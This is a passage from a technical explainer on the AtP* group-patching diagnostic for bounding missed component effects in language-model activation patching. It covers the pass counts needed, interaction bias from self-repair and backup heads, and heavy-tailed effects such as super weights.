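| 4 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.150 | −0.067 | 0.139 | 3.7 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.180 | −0.147 | 0.117 | 4.8 | 0.384 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.150 | −0.067 | 0.151 | 2.9 | 0.425 |

The largest U(n) is 0.425, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence that no component in R has an effect above about 0.43 nats. The bound is correct, since the largest true effect is 0.30. The researcher could not have set the bound at 0.40, because only five of the six tests reject at that value. The p-value for component 6 is 0.058.

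Component 6 sets the bound even though it has no effect. Only three masks included it, and their group effects ranged from −0.10 to +0.35, mostly because one of them also contained component 1. The estimate for component 5 is wrong for a similar reason. Component 1 was in one of the three masks that included component 5 and in three of the five that did not, so component 5 appeared to lower the metric when it had no effect. More masks would reduce these chance imbalances.

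Component 2 shows why the reversed hypothesis matters. Its effect is −0.10 nats, and these data can't exclude effects as large as 0.34 nats. But a conventional test gives t = 0.10/0.124 = 0.81, which is far from significant, so a careless researcher might conclude that it has no effect.

The researcher can also improve the bound by patching component 6 alone. This takes one pass and shows that its effect is zero, so the researcher can replace U(6) with 0, which lowers the bound to 0.389, now set by component 1. Patching component 1 alone shows an effect of 0.30, which lowers the bound to 0.384, set by component 5. The intersection–union argument still holds because the maximum includes either the measured effect of the component in R with the largest effect or, if the researcher hasn't patched that component alone, its U(n), which is below the true effect with probability at most 5%.

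The improved bound covers all of R, including the components just measured, but it does not give the same confidence about the unmeasured components alone. If R contained 20 equally large components with independent estimates, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a U(n) below its true effect. A researcher who measured the components with the highest U(n) and then bounded only the rest could be left with an underestimated one. Using fresh masks to bound the rest would avoid this problem.

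With so few components, an even better method is to solve for each effect directly. Masks 6 and 7 differ only in component 1, so under additivity its effect is 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30. The eight equations together determine all six effects. The running example would have only 10,000 equations for a million unknowns, too few to solve without further assumptions.

### Points to settle before implementing the algorithm

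Three details in the paper by Kramár and colleagues could mislead someone who implements the diagnostic from the text.

The pseudocode's formula for the standard deviation omits a factor of c, the number of values. The variance is the sum of squares minus c times the squared mean, all divided by c − 1, but the pseudocode subtracts the squared mean only once. The variance it computes is therefore too large by the squared mean.

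For the masks that include component 1 in the toy case, the printed formula gives a standard deviation of 0.282 instead of 0.065, which raises the combined bound from 0.43 to 0.63 nats. The error can be much larger when many small effects have the same sign. If each of a million components had an effect of +0.001 nats, masks with p = 0.01 would have a mean effect of 10 nats and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The printed formula would give a standard deviation of about 10, which is a hundred times too large.

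With enough masks per component, the error makes the bound looser, so it doesn't create false confidence. The paper describes these quantities as sample standard deviations, which suggests a misprint. The bounds in the experiments are looser than necessary only if they were computed with the printed formula.

The appendix also misstates the bound. The main text correctly defines it as the lowest θ that reaches the required confidence, but the appendix defines it as the largest θ whose combined p-value is below the target. No such largest value exists, because the p-value keeps falling as θ rises. The mistake is easy to make because the smallest threshold ruled out by the data is also the upper limit of the thresholds that have not been ruled out.

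The introduction and the pseudocode also differ on which components the masks include. The introduction describes patching random subsets of the components left after AtP has picked out those with high impact. The pseudocode draws masks over all the model's components, and the test then takes the largest p-value over only the screened-out ones. Kramár and colleagues say their reported bounds come from running this pseudocode, so their masks presumably also included the verified components.

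Both versions give unbiased estimates under additivity, but their bounds can differ greatly. The verified components are the most likely to have large effects, and each large effect that only some masks include adds noise to all the other estimates. Suppose component 1 in the toy case had been in the verified set. If the masks still include it, component 6 still sets the bound on the other five at 0.425 nats. If the same masks leave component 1 out, the group effects range only from −0.10 to +0.05, and the bound falls to about 0.15 nats, compared with a true largest effect of 0.10 nats among the five.

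A researcher who has already drawn masks over all components doesn't need to repeat the passes. For a single prompt pair, the effects of the verified components are known exactly, so the researcher can subtract each one from the effect of every group that includes that component. If effects are additive, this gives the same numbers as leaving the verified components out of the groups.

### The assumption of normality

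Welch's test assumes that the group effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues state that their test relies on populations being approximately unbiased, normal and unskewed, and report that this tended to hold when they inspected the data. For a single prompt pair, there is also good theoretical reason to expect approximate normality if effects are additive, because each group effect is then a sum of many independent contributions. Such sums are close to normal unless a few contributions dominate.

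This argument can be weaker when there are several prompt pairs. If patching changes the metric by about 1 nat on some prompts and 5 nats on others, the group effects form two clusters instead of one bell curve. The toy case also fits a bell curve poorly because its six components can produce only a few distinct totals, so its 95% confidence level is approximate.

The intersection–union argument makes the normality assumption less demanding, because the proof requires a valid test at level α only for n*, a component whose true effect is large. With α at 5%, the normal approximation has to be accurate near the 5% point of the distribution. A Bonferroni correction for a million components would instead depend on probabilities of about 1 in 20 million, where small departures from normality can cause large errors.

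Kramár and colleagues suggest an alternative, the nonparametric bootstrap, which they say may be more reliable but takes more computation. The researcher draws m passes at random, with replacement, from the m recorded ones, recomputes every d(n), and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The results show how much each estimate varies, without assuming a normal distribution. A thousand repetitions are enough to locate a 5% point reasonably well, but far too few for a Bonferroni-corrected level.

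The bootstrap needs no further forward passes, but the six running totals are no longer enough. The researcher has to store which components were in each mask, or the random seeds that generated the masks. For 10,000 masks over a million components, storing one bit per component for each mask takes about 1.25 gigabytes.

Resampling can only reuse group effects that have already been measured. Suppose a large effect appears only when two particular components are patched together. With p = 0.01, a mask contains both with probability 1 in 10,000, so there is about a 37% chance that none of 10,000 passes includes the pair. In that case, every bootstrap sample will also lack the effect.

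## How many forward passes does group patching need, and how did it perform?

Group patching is useful only if it takes far fewer forward passes than patching every component. Kramár and colleagues give no formula for the number of passes, m, but we can derive one for a single prompt pair if effects are additive. The calculations below are illustrative and are not results from the paper.

### The noise in one component's estimate

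The noise in d(n) comes from the other components in the masks. Component j adds I(j) to the group effect with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)·I(j)². Components join the mask independently, so their variances add up to p(1 − p)·V, where V is the sum of I(j)² over every component except n.

The estimate is the difference between an average over about pm masks with n and an average over about (1 − p)m masks without it. Its variance is therefore

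Var d(n) ≈ p(1 − p)·V · [1/(pm) + 1/((1 − p)m)] = V/m.

The bracket equals 1/(p(1 − p)m), so p cancels. Larger groups make each group effect noisier but put each component in more masks, and these two changes offset each other exactly.

If no single component dominates, V is almost the same for every n. Each estimate then has a standard error of about S/√m, where S is the square root of the sum of the squared effects in R. In the six-component case, S is 0.32 nats and m is 8, so the standard error for a component with no effect should be about 0.113 nats. The eight masks gave higher standard errors for the three such components (0.117, 0.139 and 0.151), partly because each component was in only three or four masks.

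### From the noise to the number of passes

The bound is the largest U(n) in R, where U(n) is |d(n)| plus a critical value times the standard error. If every true effect is tiny, the largest |d(n)| is mostly noise. The largest of r independent draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln r) standard deviations from the mean, which is 5.26 for a million. With z as the critical value of the normal distribution,

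bound ≈ (z + √(2 ln r)) · S/√m, so m ≈ (z + √(2 ln r))² · (S/θ)².

In the running example, suppose S is 0.5 nats, as it would be if each of the million components had an effect of 0.0005 nats, or if 10,000 had effects of 0.005 nats and the rest had none. Ruling out effects of θ = 0.05 nats with 99% confidence requires z = 2.33 and m of about 7.58² × 10² = 5,750. Exhaustive patching would take 1,000,000 passes. If the researcher uses the full budget of 10,000 passes, the bound falls to about 0.038 nats.

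The term √(2 ln r) is needed, even though the test requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because some of a million noisy estimates will be far from zero by chance. The researcher needs enough passes to bring even those below θ. A Bonferroni correction would raise z as well, to 5.61, and roughly double the number of passes to 11,800.

The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change from the running example | Passes needed |
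|---|---|
| None (r = 1,000,000, S = 0.5, θ = 0.05, 99% confidence) | 5,750 |
| θ = 0.1 | 1,440 |
| θ = 0.01 | 144,000 |
| S = 1 | 23,000 |
| r = 10,000, same S | 4,380 |
| r = 1 billion, same S | 7,680 |
| 90% confidence | 4,270 |
| 99.9% confidence | 6,970 |

Extra confidence takes few additional passes, but halving θ quadruples the number needed. The rows for r are a little misleading, because a larger R usually has a larger S. If the typical effect stays at 0.0005 nats, S grows with √r and the number of passes grows slightly faster than r. For the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla 70B, S would be 26 nats and m about 21 million. At a thousand passes a second, that would take six hours, compared with a month for patching each node separately.

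Group patching therefore saves passes only when θ is well above the typical effect. In the running example, it needs as many passes as exhaustive patching once θ falls to about 0.004 nats, which is 7.6 times the root-mean-square effect.

A researcher who doesn't know S in advance can estimate it from a pilot of a hundred passes. For a single prompt pair, the group effects have a standard deviation of S·√(p(1 − p)), so the pilot gives a reasonable estimate unless a few components dominate. With p = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.05 nats would imply an S of about 0.5 nats.

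The formula somewhat underestimates the number of passes needed when p is small. With p = 0.01 and 5,750 passes, the average component is in 57 masks, but among a million components a few will be in fewer than 30, and their estimates are much noisier. Allowing for this raises the number to between 6,500 and 7,000 passes. With p = 0.03, the average component is in about 170 masks and the formula is close to correct.

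It also assumes that every effect in R is far below θ. If one component has an effect of 0.04 nats, the bound can't reliably fall below 0.05 until its standard error is small compared with the remaining 0.01. An even chance of success would take about 13,500 passes. Patching that component alone would take far fewer.

Patching the components with the highest U(n) one at a time is a good idea even when their estimates are high only by chance. In the running example, about 3,500 group passes followed by 300 single patches would give roughly the same bound as 5,750 group passes.

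### Keeping large components out of the masks

Each component in the masks adds the square of its effect to S², so a few large ones can account for most of the passes needed. If the masks also include one verified component with an effect of 0.5 nats, S² rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and the number of passes doubles to 11,500. Ten such components would raise it to about 63,000. Leaving them out, or subtracting their known effects afterwards, adds no passes.

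This also suggests how far down the AtP ranking to verify. Measuring one more component takes one pass and removes I(n)² from S², which saves about 57.5 × I(n)²/θ² group passes. In the running example, each verification saves more passes than it uses until the measured effects drop below about 0.007 nats.

### What variation between prompts adds

With several prompt pairs, each pass draws one at random, and the group effect varies with the pair as well as with the mask. Let T be the total of all the effects in R on one pair. Leaving aside variation in component n's own effect, the variance becomes

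Var d(n) ≈ [average of S² over prompt pairs + p/(1 − p) · (variance of T between pairs)] / m.

The average of S² uses the effects on individual pairs, before they are averaged. A component that raises the metric by 0.1 nats on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, but it adds as much noise as one with a constant effect of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues report that such cancellation across prompts is common.

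The second term now depends on p. Suppose the average of S² is still 0.25, but T has a standard deviation of 5 nats between pairs. With p = 0.01, the second term is also about 0.25, so the number of passes needed doubles to roughly 11,500. With p = 0.03, the second term is about 0.77, and the number needed is 23,500. A researcher could remove most of this term by comparing each group effect only with others from the same prompt pair.

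Components that matter on only a few prompts are harder to bound. Suppose a component has an effect of 1 nat on a tenth of the pairs and none on the rest, so its average effect is 0.1 nats. With p = 0.01 and 5,750 passes, only about six passes would include the component on a pair where it matters. This alone gives its estimate a standard error of about 0.04 nats, six times that of a component with a steady effect.

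### The cost per prompt pair

Despite this extra noise, the diagnostic compares better with verification for a set of prompt pairs than for a single pair. Verifying 1,024 components on 120 pairs takes 122,880 passes, because the researcher has to patch each component on every pair. A group-patching pass uses only one pair, but because that pair is drawn at random, the pass still helps estimate the average over the whole set.

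If the formula gives 5,750 passes, the diagnostic needs 5.6 times as many passes as verifying 1,024 components on a single pair. Over 120 pairs, that is 48 passes per pair, about a twentieth of what verification needs. Even if variation between prompts doubled m, the diagnostic would add less than a tenth to the passes needed for verification.

Kramár and colleagues make the same comparison and say the diagnostic on a set of prompts is "substantially cheaper" than verifying 1,024 nodes. They also recommend group patching for finding large components across many prompts when the components, such as whole layers, are too coarse for AtP.

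### The test on Pythia

The experiments in the paper cover Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. For the 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues ran the diagnostic on all the prompts they investigated:

- **City:** the Barcelona and Beijing pair.
- **Names:** a pair in which Michael and Jessica go to a bar, Michael gives a drink to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Jessica".
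- **Random text:** a pair of unrelated passages from the Pile, a large collection of text.
- **Name set:** 120 pairs built from six names, on a task like the one above.
- **Article set:** 100 pairs that test whether the model chooses "a" or "an" before a noun.

They treated every node outside the AtP* top 1,024 as screened out, and computed upper bounds on the effects of these nodes at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence for a range of compute budgets. They had also patched each node individually, so they could compare the bounds with the true effects.

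The paper plots the bounds as curves without giving their values in the text. It singles out two cases. In the first, on a single prompt pair, AtP* had missed a node with a large effect, and the sampling found "the true biggest false negative reasonably early". In the second, on a set of prompts, AtP* had missed no node with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as the budget grew.

Both results match the theory's predictions. When R contains a large effect, more passes lower the bound towards that effect and then make little difference. When it doesn't, the bound keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

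This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a 99% bound holds 99% of the time. Testing that would take many repetitions with fresh masks on the same prompts, and the paper doesn't report a success rate from such a test. If 299 repetitions produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that the bound fails at most 1% of the time. The true effects need measuring only once, so most of the computation would go to the group passes.

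The evidence on p is less direct. Kramár and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.03 after finding early on that larger values consistently did worse. But they were tuning group patching to find the components with the largest effects, and chose the settings that did so with the least compute, not those that gave the tightest bound. If effects were additive, p should make almost no difference on a single prompt pair, so larger values probably did worse because the patched components interact.

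They suggest running the diagnostic only when missed components are a serious concern. They also caution that they tested only a small set of prompts, because finding the true effects takes a lot of compute, and that other families of models may behave differently.

### Fitting a regression to random groups

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses similar data for a different purpose. Its method, COAR (component attribution via regression), disables random groups of components and learns to predict the model's output from which ones were disabled. Each component is a set of the model's weights, such as a filter in an image classifier, and COAR usually disables it by setting those weights to zero instead of replacing activations. The output is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one.

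For each input, COAR fits a linear regression with one coefficient per component. A component's coefficient estimates how much it contributes to the output while a fixed share of the components, typically 2.5% to 10%, is disabled. This equals the effect of disabling the component alone if the components' effects add up, but it can differ if they interact. COAR's coefficients are designed to predict the effect of disabling groups of components.

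Shah and colleagues check the fit by disabling new random groups and calculating the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. The results for four models were:

| Model | Components | Passes per input | Share disabled in fitting and test | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 | 50,000 | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.65 |
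| GPT-2 (text) | 64,512 | 200,000 | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (text) | 55,552 | 100,000 | 2.5% | 0.66 |

On ResNet-50, adding up the effects of disabling components one at a time predicted group effects with a correlation of 0.34, about half of COAR's. COAR's coefficients are therefore better for predicting group effects, but they are not interchangeable with the single-component effects that the AtP* diagnostic is meant to bound.

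COAR also used more passes than there were components in every one of these models. A researcher who wanted only the largest single effect in GPT-2 could disable each of the 64,512 components alone, using about a third as many passes as COAR. In one comparison on ResNet-18, cutting COAR's passes fivefold lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65, but that still left 10,000 passes for 2,306 components.

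The correlation does not bound the largest missed effect, because a component can have a large effect and still account for little of the variance between random groups. Under additivity, component n's share of the variance is I(n)²/S². Suppose S is 0.5 nats and a regression gets every coefficient right except one, assigning zero to a component whose effect is 0.1 nats. That component accounts for 0.01/0.25 = 4% of the variance, so the correlation is still √0.96 ≈ 0.98, even though the missed effect is twice the 0.05-nat threshold.

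Correlation also does not measure scale. If every coefficient were half its true size, the correlation would not change, but a researcher who used the largest coefficient as an upper limit would set that limit too low by a factor of two. The AtP* diagnostic avoids both problems by testing each component separately and adding a margin for the noise in its estimate.

### Later work

No later study appears to reuse the AtP* diagnostic or test it on other models, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhang and Wang address the same concern with a score that flags components whose attribution-patching estimates are likely to be wrong. Correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute.

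The score works well for components with larger effects. Within each of the top three quartiles of true effect, it ranked an unreliable estimate above a reliable one more than 97% of the time. It could help a researcher decide which components to patch next, but it does not give an upper bound on the effect of an unflagged component.

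## What happens to the bound when components interact?

The bound concerns the effect of patching each component alone, but group patching measures the effects of patching several together. Inferring individual effects from these measurements requires assuming that effects add. If components interact, the estimates from random masks can converge to the wrong values, and extra forward passes then make the researcher more confident in a bound that is too low.

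### The interaction bias

In the appendix to the AtP* paper, Kramár and colleagues analyse a simple form of interaction. A group's effect is the sum of its members' separate effects, plus an extra term for every pair in the group:

I(η) = Σ I(n) over components in η + Σ σ(n, n′) over pairs in η.

The interaction σ(n, n′) is whatever patching both components adds to, or takes away from, the sum of their separate effects. The proof compares masks that include component n with masks that leave it out:

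1. Without n, the group effect has some expected value B. It contains every other component's effect multiplied by p, and every interaction between two other components multiplied by p², because both must be in the mask.
2. With n, the expected value still contains B, because the other components join the mask independently of n. It also contains I(n), plus σ(n, n′) for each n′ in the mask, which happens with probability p.
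3. Subtracting one from the other cancels B and leaves

E[d(n)] = I(n) + p · Σ σ(n, n′) over all n′ other than n.

The bias is therefore p times the sum of n's interactions with all other components. Kramár and colleagues call it small, but in the running example that sum has 999,999 terms. Suppose the interactions of the component with the largest effect add up to −0.5 nats, an average of half a millionth of a nat each. With p = 0.01, the estimate of its effect is 0.005 nats too low, which is one standard error if S is 0.5 nats and m is 10,000. If this component sets the bound, the chance that a 95% bound is too low rises from 5% to about 26%. Using 40,000 passes halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, which raises that chance to about 64%.

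If interactions bias a component's estimated effect away from zero, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid. Interactions among the other components only add noise, which the standard error already reflects. By the intersection–union argument, the guarantee depends only on the interactions of the component with the largest effect in R.

Interactions can involve more than two components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that a joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. The argument above extends to these terms, so an interaction between n and k other components is multiplied by p^k in the expected estimate. The expected estimate is therefore a polynomial in p that equals I(n) at p = 0. It is also the average effect of adding n to a random group of other patched components.

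### Two components that back each other up

Suppose components F and G are redundant, like D and E in the earlier five-component example. Patching either alone has no effect, but patching both has an effect of +1 nat. Their interaction is therefore +1 nat, and group patching gives each component an expected estimate of p nats, which is 0.01 or 0.03 nats at the two values of p that Kramár and colleagues used.

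The bound remains valid here because both true effects are zero, but the researcher would probably not notice the pair. At p = 0.01, only one mask in 10,000 contains both components on average, and chance alone would make the largest of a million estimates about 0.026 nats. At p = 0.03, about nine do, and the estimates average 0.03 nats with a standard error of 0.011, so the pair might or might not stand out. A larger p makes backups easier to find, but it also increases the bias in every other estimate.

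### A component whose effect disappears in groups

Suppose patching a component alone has an effect of 0.5 nats, but the effect disappears when any of 50 other components is also patched. A mask leaves out all 50 with probability (1 − p)^50, so the expected estimate is 0.5 × (1 − p)^50.

| Inclusion probability, p | Expected estimate (nats) | Typical U(n) after 10,000 passes, 95% confidence (nats) |
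|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

These upper limits assume that the rest of R has an S of 0.5 nats. If no other component has a higher limit, the researcher would report with 95% confidence that no component in R has an effect above 0.34 nats, or 0.13 nats, even though one has an effect of 0.5 nats. The bound would be wrong more often than the 5% of the time that 95% confidence allows. At p = 0.01, it would be correct only if the estimate were more than six standard errors above its expected value.

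The pairwise formula describes this case poorly. Each of the 50 interactions is −0.5 nats, so the formula predicts estimates of 0.25 and −0.25 instead of 0.30 and 0.11. It subtracts the effect once for each of the 50 components that is in the mask, although the effect can disappear only once.

A chain of 51 components that pass a signal from one to the next would behave in the same way. Patching any one of them would break the chain and have an effect of 0.5 nats, and patching more would add nothing. Each component's expected estimate would be 0.30 nats at p = 0.01.

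### Why components interact in a transformer

Some interactions come from simple arithmetic, such as attention's multiplication of weights by values. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) works through an example of how a product makes two interventions interact. If a model multiplies 2 by 3, raising the 2 by one adds 3 to the result and raising the 3 by one adds 2, but doing both adds 6 rather than 5. Activation functions can also make neurons in successive layers interact. Zhang and Wang note that a joint patch adds a curvature term for every pair of components, and that the work of measuring these terms grows with the square of the number of components. A million components form about 500 billion pairs.

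Self-repair is a more troublesome source of interaction. When a researcher disables one component, later ones change their behaviour and partly compensate, which McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the Hydra effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. The metric was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. Three attention heads known as name movers contributed 2.52 to this difference directly, but setting the outputs of all three to zero lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29.

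The direct contribution of eight documented backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads had risen from −0.77 to +0.39. When Gong and colleagues kept the eight backup heads from responding by holding them at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57.

Normalisation layers make otherwise independent components interact. They divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, so a patch that shrinks the stream enlarges the other contributions to it after division. Suppose two perpendicular contributions have lengths 3 and 4, so that their sum has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives them lengths 0.6 and 0.8. If a patch removes the longer one, the other grows from 0.6 to 1 without any change in the component that produced it. This effect accounts for only part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. When the divisors were fixed at their original values,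 the backup heads kept about 81% of the growth in their effects.

The metric itself can also create interactions. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens and favours the correct one by 4 logits, which gives a negative log-probability of 0.018 nats. A patch that removes 2 logits from this margin raises that figure by 0.11 nats, and a second such patch raises it by another 0.57. The pair's effect is about three times the sum of the separate effects, even though the patches' effects on the logits are additive. Kramár and colleagues point out that the logit difference is linear in the final logits, which removes this source of interaction, but its value depends on which wrong answer the researcher compares with. Once the researcher has patched much of the model, the joint effect is instead smaller than the sum, because the output approaches the model's output on the contrasting prompt and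 further patches change it little.

Finally, a random mask combines activations that no real prompt would produce together. In the city example with p = 0.01, about 1% of the components carry values from the Beijing prompt while the rest carry values computed from the Barcelona prompt. Every value copied from the Beijing prompt is realistic, but the model has never processed the mixture. Any joint patch creates such a mixture, so this source is hard to separate from the others.

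### How far from additive are real joint patches?

Gong and colleagues compared the effect of disabling several heads together with the sum of their separate effects. The figures are falls in the logit difference, averaged over four sets of prompts:

| Heads disabled | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
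| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| Random set of the same size | – | – | about 1 |

The random set is the closest match to group patching, and Gong and colleagues call it approximately additive, though they give no exact figure. This is encouraging, because a random group rarely contains most of a circuit. But they set outputs to zero instead of copying them from a contrasting prompt, and their set has only eleven heads, while a single mask in the diagnostic has thousands of components.

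Like the diagnostic, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* uses contrasting prompts, with 1,000 prompt pairs for the same task and model. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Patching only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but patching them after the circuit raised it by 1.08. If the effects were additive, these two changes would be the same.

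Its measurements of smaller groups include real examples of both invented cases. One backup head, L10H2, had an effect of 0.05 alone and 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. The effect of another, L11H2, changed from −0.36 to +0.24 when they were disabled. Three other documented backups hardly interacted with the name movers (0.02 or less), so a head labeled "backup" does not always have a large interaction.

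Interactions that hide effects were more consistent. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before, and others use this information to stop the model from repeating it. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. We would expect this from components in a chain, and interactions of this kind make the bound too low.

The choice of prompts also affects how much components interact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves a limit on how strongly a component can interact with the rest of the model. The limit is proportional to how far the change of prompt moves the component, and to how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. A researcher can check for interactions by scoring heads in two ways, patching contrasting activations into the clean run or clean activations into the contrasting run. Without interactions, both give the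 same scores. On GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed in one singular or plural word, but 0.509 on the naming task when the contrasting prompts used different names with no repetition.

Signs of redundancy also appear outside the naming task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models and found that structurally different circuits performed the same computation. They attribute this partly to redundant routes, which make individual connections dispensable. Such redundancy would produce backup pairs in the same model family that Kramár and colleagues used, though the study does not measure additivity.

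These results don't measure the bias in the diagnostic itself. Most of the detailed measurements concern whole heads in a small model, while Kramár and colleagues patched neurons and parts of heads at single token positions. Each of those patches disturbs the model less, but each mask contains many more of them. The diagnostic showed no obvious failure in their two highlighted tests on Pythia-12B, where they knew the true effects, but we would not expect two tests to reveal an error that depends on the interactions of a single component.

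### Reducing and detecting the bias

A smaller p would reduce this error. At p = 0.001, the component with 50 maskers would have an expected estimate of 0.48 nats, close to the true 0.50. But each component would then be in only about ten of 10,000 masks, and about 45 of the million would be in none, so the data could not bound the effects of those 45. Restoring an average of 100 masks per component would take 100,000 passes, a tenth as many as patching every component separately. Kramár and colleagues chose their values of p to make the search fast, so their trials do not show whether a smaller p makes the bounds more reliable.

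A researcher could also run the diagnostic at two values of p and compare the estimates. If effects are additive, the estimates should differ only by noise, so getting 0.30 and 0.11 for the same component would be a clear warning. A quicker check is whether the average group effect triples when p triples, as it should under additivity. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in that average, so passing this check is only weak evidence of additivity.

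With estimates at two values, the researcher can draw a straight line through them and extend it to p = 0. For p = 0.01 and p = 0.03, this gives

extrapolated estimate = 1.5 × d(n) at 0.01 − 0.5 × d(n) at 0.03.

For the backup pair, the result is 0.015 − 0.015 = 0, which is exactly right because the interaction is pairwise. For the component with 50 maskers, it is 0.40 nats, which is better than 0.30 but still too low. Extrapolation also magnifies noise, so reaching the same precision takes four times as many passes (23,000 instead of 5,750 in the running example), even with the best division of passes between the two values.

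Both methods fail when masking is widespread. Suppose 1,000 components, instead of 50, can each hide the 0.5-nat effect. They make up only 0.1% of R, but a mask with p = 0.01 contains about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is 0.00004. The estimates at both values of p are then practically zero, as is the extrapolation, and the researcher has no sign that anything is wrong. These calculations use invented cases, not experiments on a model, but they show why agreement between two values of p cannot prove additivity.

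Patching suspects one at a time takes less compute and is often more useful. A component with an estimated effect of 0.30 or even 0.11 nats would stand out among a million components whose chance errors rarely exceed 0.026. Patching it alone in a single pass would then show its true effect of 0.5 and correct the bound. This does not help with the component that 1,000 others can mask, because it never becomes a suspect. It also makes backups look unimportant, since patching F or G alone shows no effect.

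A random sample can provide a broader check. The researcher patches, say, 1,000 randomly chosen components one at a time and compares each measured effect with its group estimate. If none differs by more than noise can explain, the count bound for clean samples implies, with 95% confidence, that at most 2,989 of the million components have clearly biased estimates. Serious bias would then be rare, but the estimate for the component with the largest effect could still be seriously biased.

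Finding backups requires a different measurement. Gong and colleagues start with a set of heads already known to matter, measure every other head's effect with that set working and with it disabled, and rank the heads by how much their effects grow. In a test on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for AtP* with GradDrop on the intact model. However, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were documented backups.

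The method takes two passes per candidate, or two million passes in the running example. Comparing AtP* scores from the intact and disabled models did almost as well, at 93.8%, and needs no separate pass for each component. A researcher could therefore patch the verified components, run AtP* again and verify whatever has risen in the ranking. This would find backups for components the search had already found. It would still miss a pair like F and G, because neither has a large enough effect alone to be verified.

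## How do heavy-tailed effects weaken these bounds?

A random sample can miss large effects even when components do not interact. If effects are heavy-tailed, a few components have much larger effects than the rest, and a one-at-a-time sample will usually contain none of them. Group patching includes them, but only in a small share of its masks, and its test works best when no component dominates. How much the bounds weaken depends on how the effects in R are distributed.

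### What is known about the distribution

Kramár and colleagues plot the true effects for four sizes of Pythia model, and they show neurons and attention components separately because they expected the typical sizes to differ. In one of the plots for attention components, the axis runs from 1 nat down to a ten-millionth of a nat. A range this wide could simply mean that many effects are tiny, so it doesn't prove that the tail is heavy. That depends on how quickly effects become rarer toward the top of the range, and Kramár and colleagues do not fit a curve to that part.

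The plots also cover all components, while R contains only those that AtP ranked low. If a component has a small estimate and a large true effect, nearly all of that effect is AtP's error. The distribution of AtP's errors is therefore a better guide to the effects in R than the distribution of effects across all components.

In the GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, where four components account for 80% of the error, a random sample of 1% of the components would miss all four 96% of the time. But errors are not always so concentrated. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons in each layer, Zhang and colleagues measured neurons in order of their estimated effects and counted how many they had to measure to bring a layer's total error down to 1% of the total size of its true effects. They had to measure 32 neurons for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for naming a person, and 5,664,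 or 40% of the layer, for completing facts.

The error was small to begin with, about 1.4% for verb agreement and 1.8% for facts on a subset of the same prompts. On verb agreement, 32 neurons accounted for more than a quarter of it. The slow progress on facts may mean that the error is spread thinly over thousands of neurons. It could also mean that some neurons with low estimates, which this order reaches last, have large errors and are the missed components.

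### Single weights that a model depends on

Studies that delete parts of a model have found extremely concentrated effects. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, from 5.67 to 1,211 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. That is an increase of about 5.4 nats per token. Setting 7,000 other weights to zero, chosen for their large magnitude, raised perplexity only to 6.08, or by 0.07 nats. In nats, the single weight's effect was about 77 times that of the other 7,000 together, although some of them were larger in magnitude.

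Yu and colleagues list between one and six "super weights" for each model in their directory. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 700,000 chance of including any given super weight.

Later results are mixed. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the finding on two sizes of OLMo, an open model, but could not reproduce it in every modern model by deleting the largest weights. This may be because size is a poor guide to finding super weights, which Yu and colleagues had located by looking for spikes in activations. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Removing a very small number of these experts significantly lowers output quality, particularly in mathematical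 reasoning.

These studies delete parts of the model, so they are only indirect evidence about activation patching. A super weight creates one huge activation whose size and position are the same for every prompt. Replacing that activation with its value on the contrasting prompt would change almost nothing, so the measured effect could be close to zero. Super weights show that one weight among billions can dominate a model's output, but not that the effects on a given prompt pair have a heavy tail.

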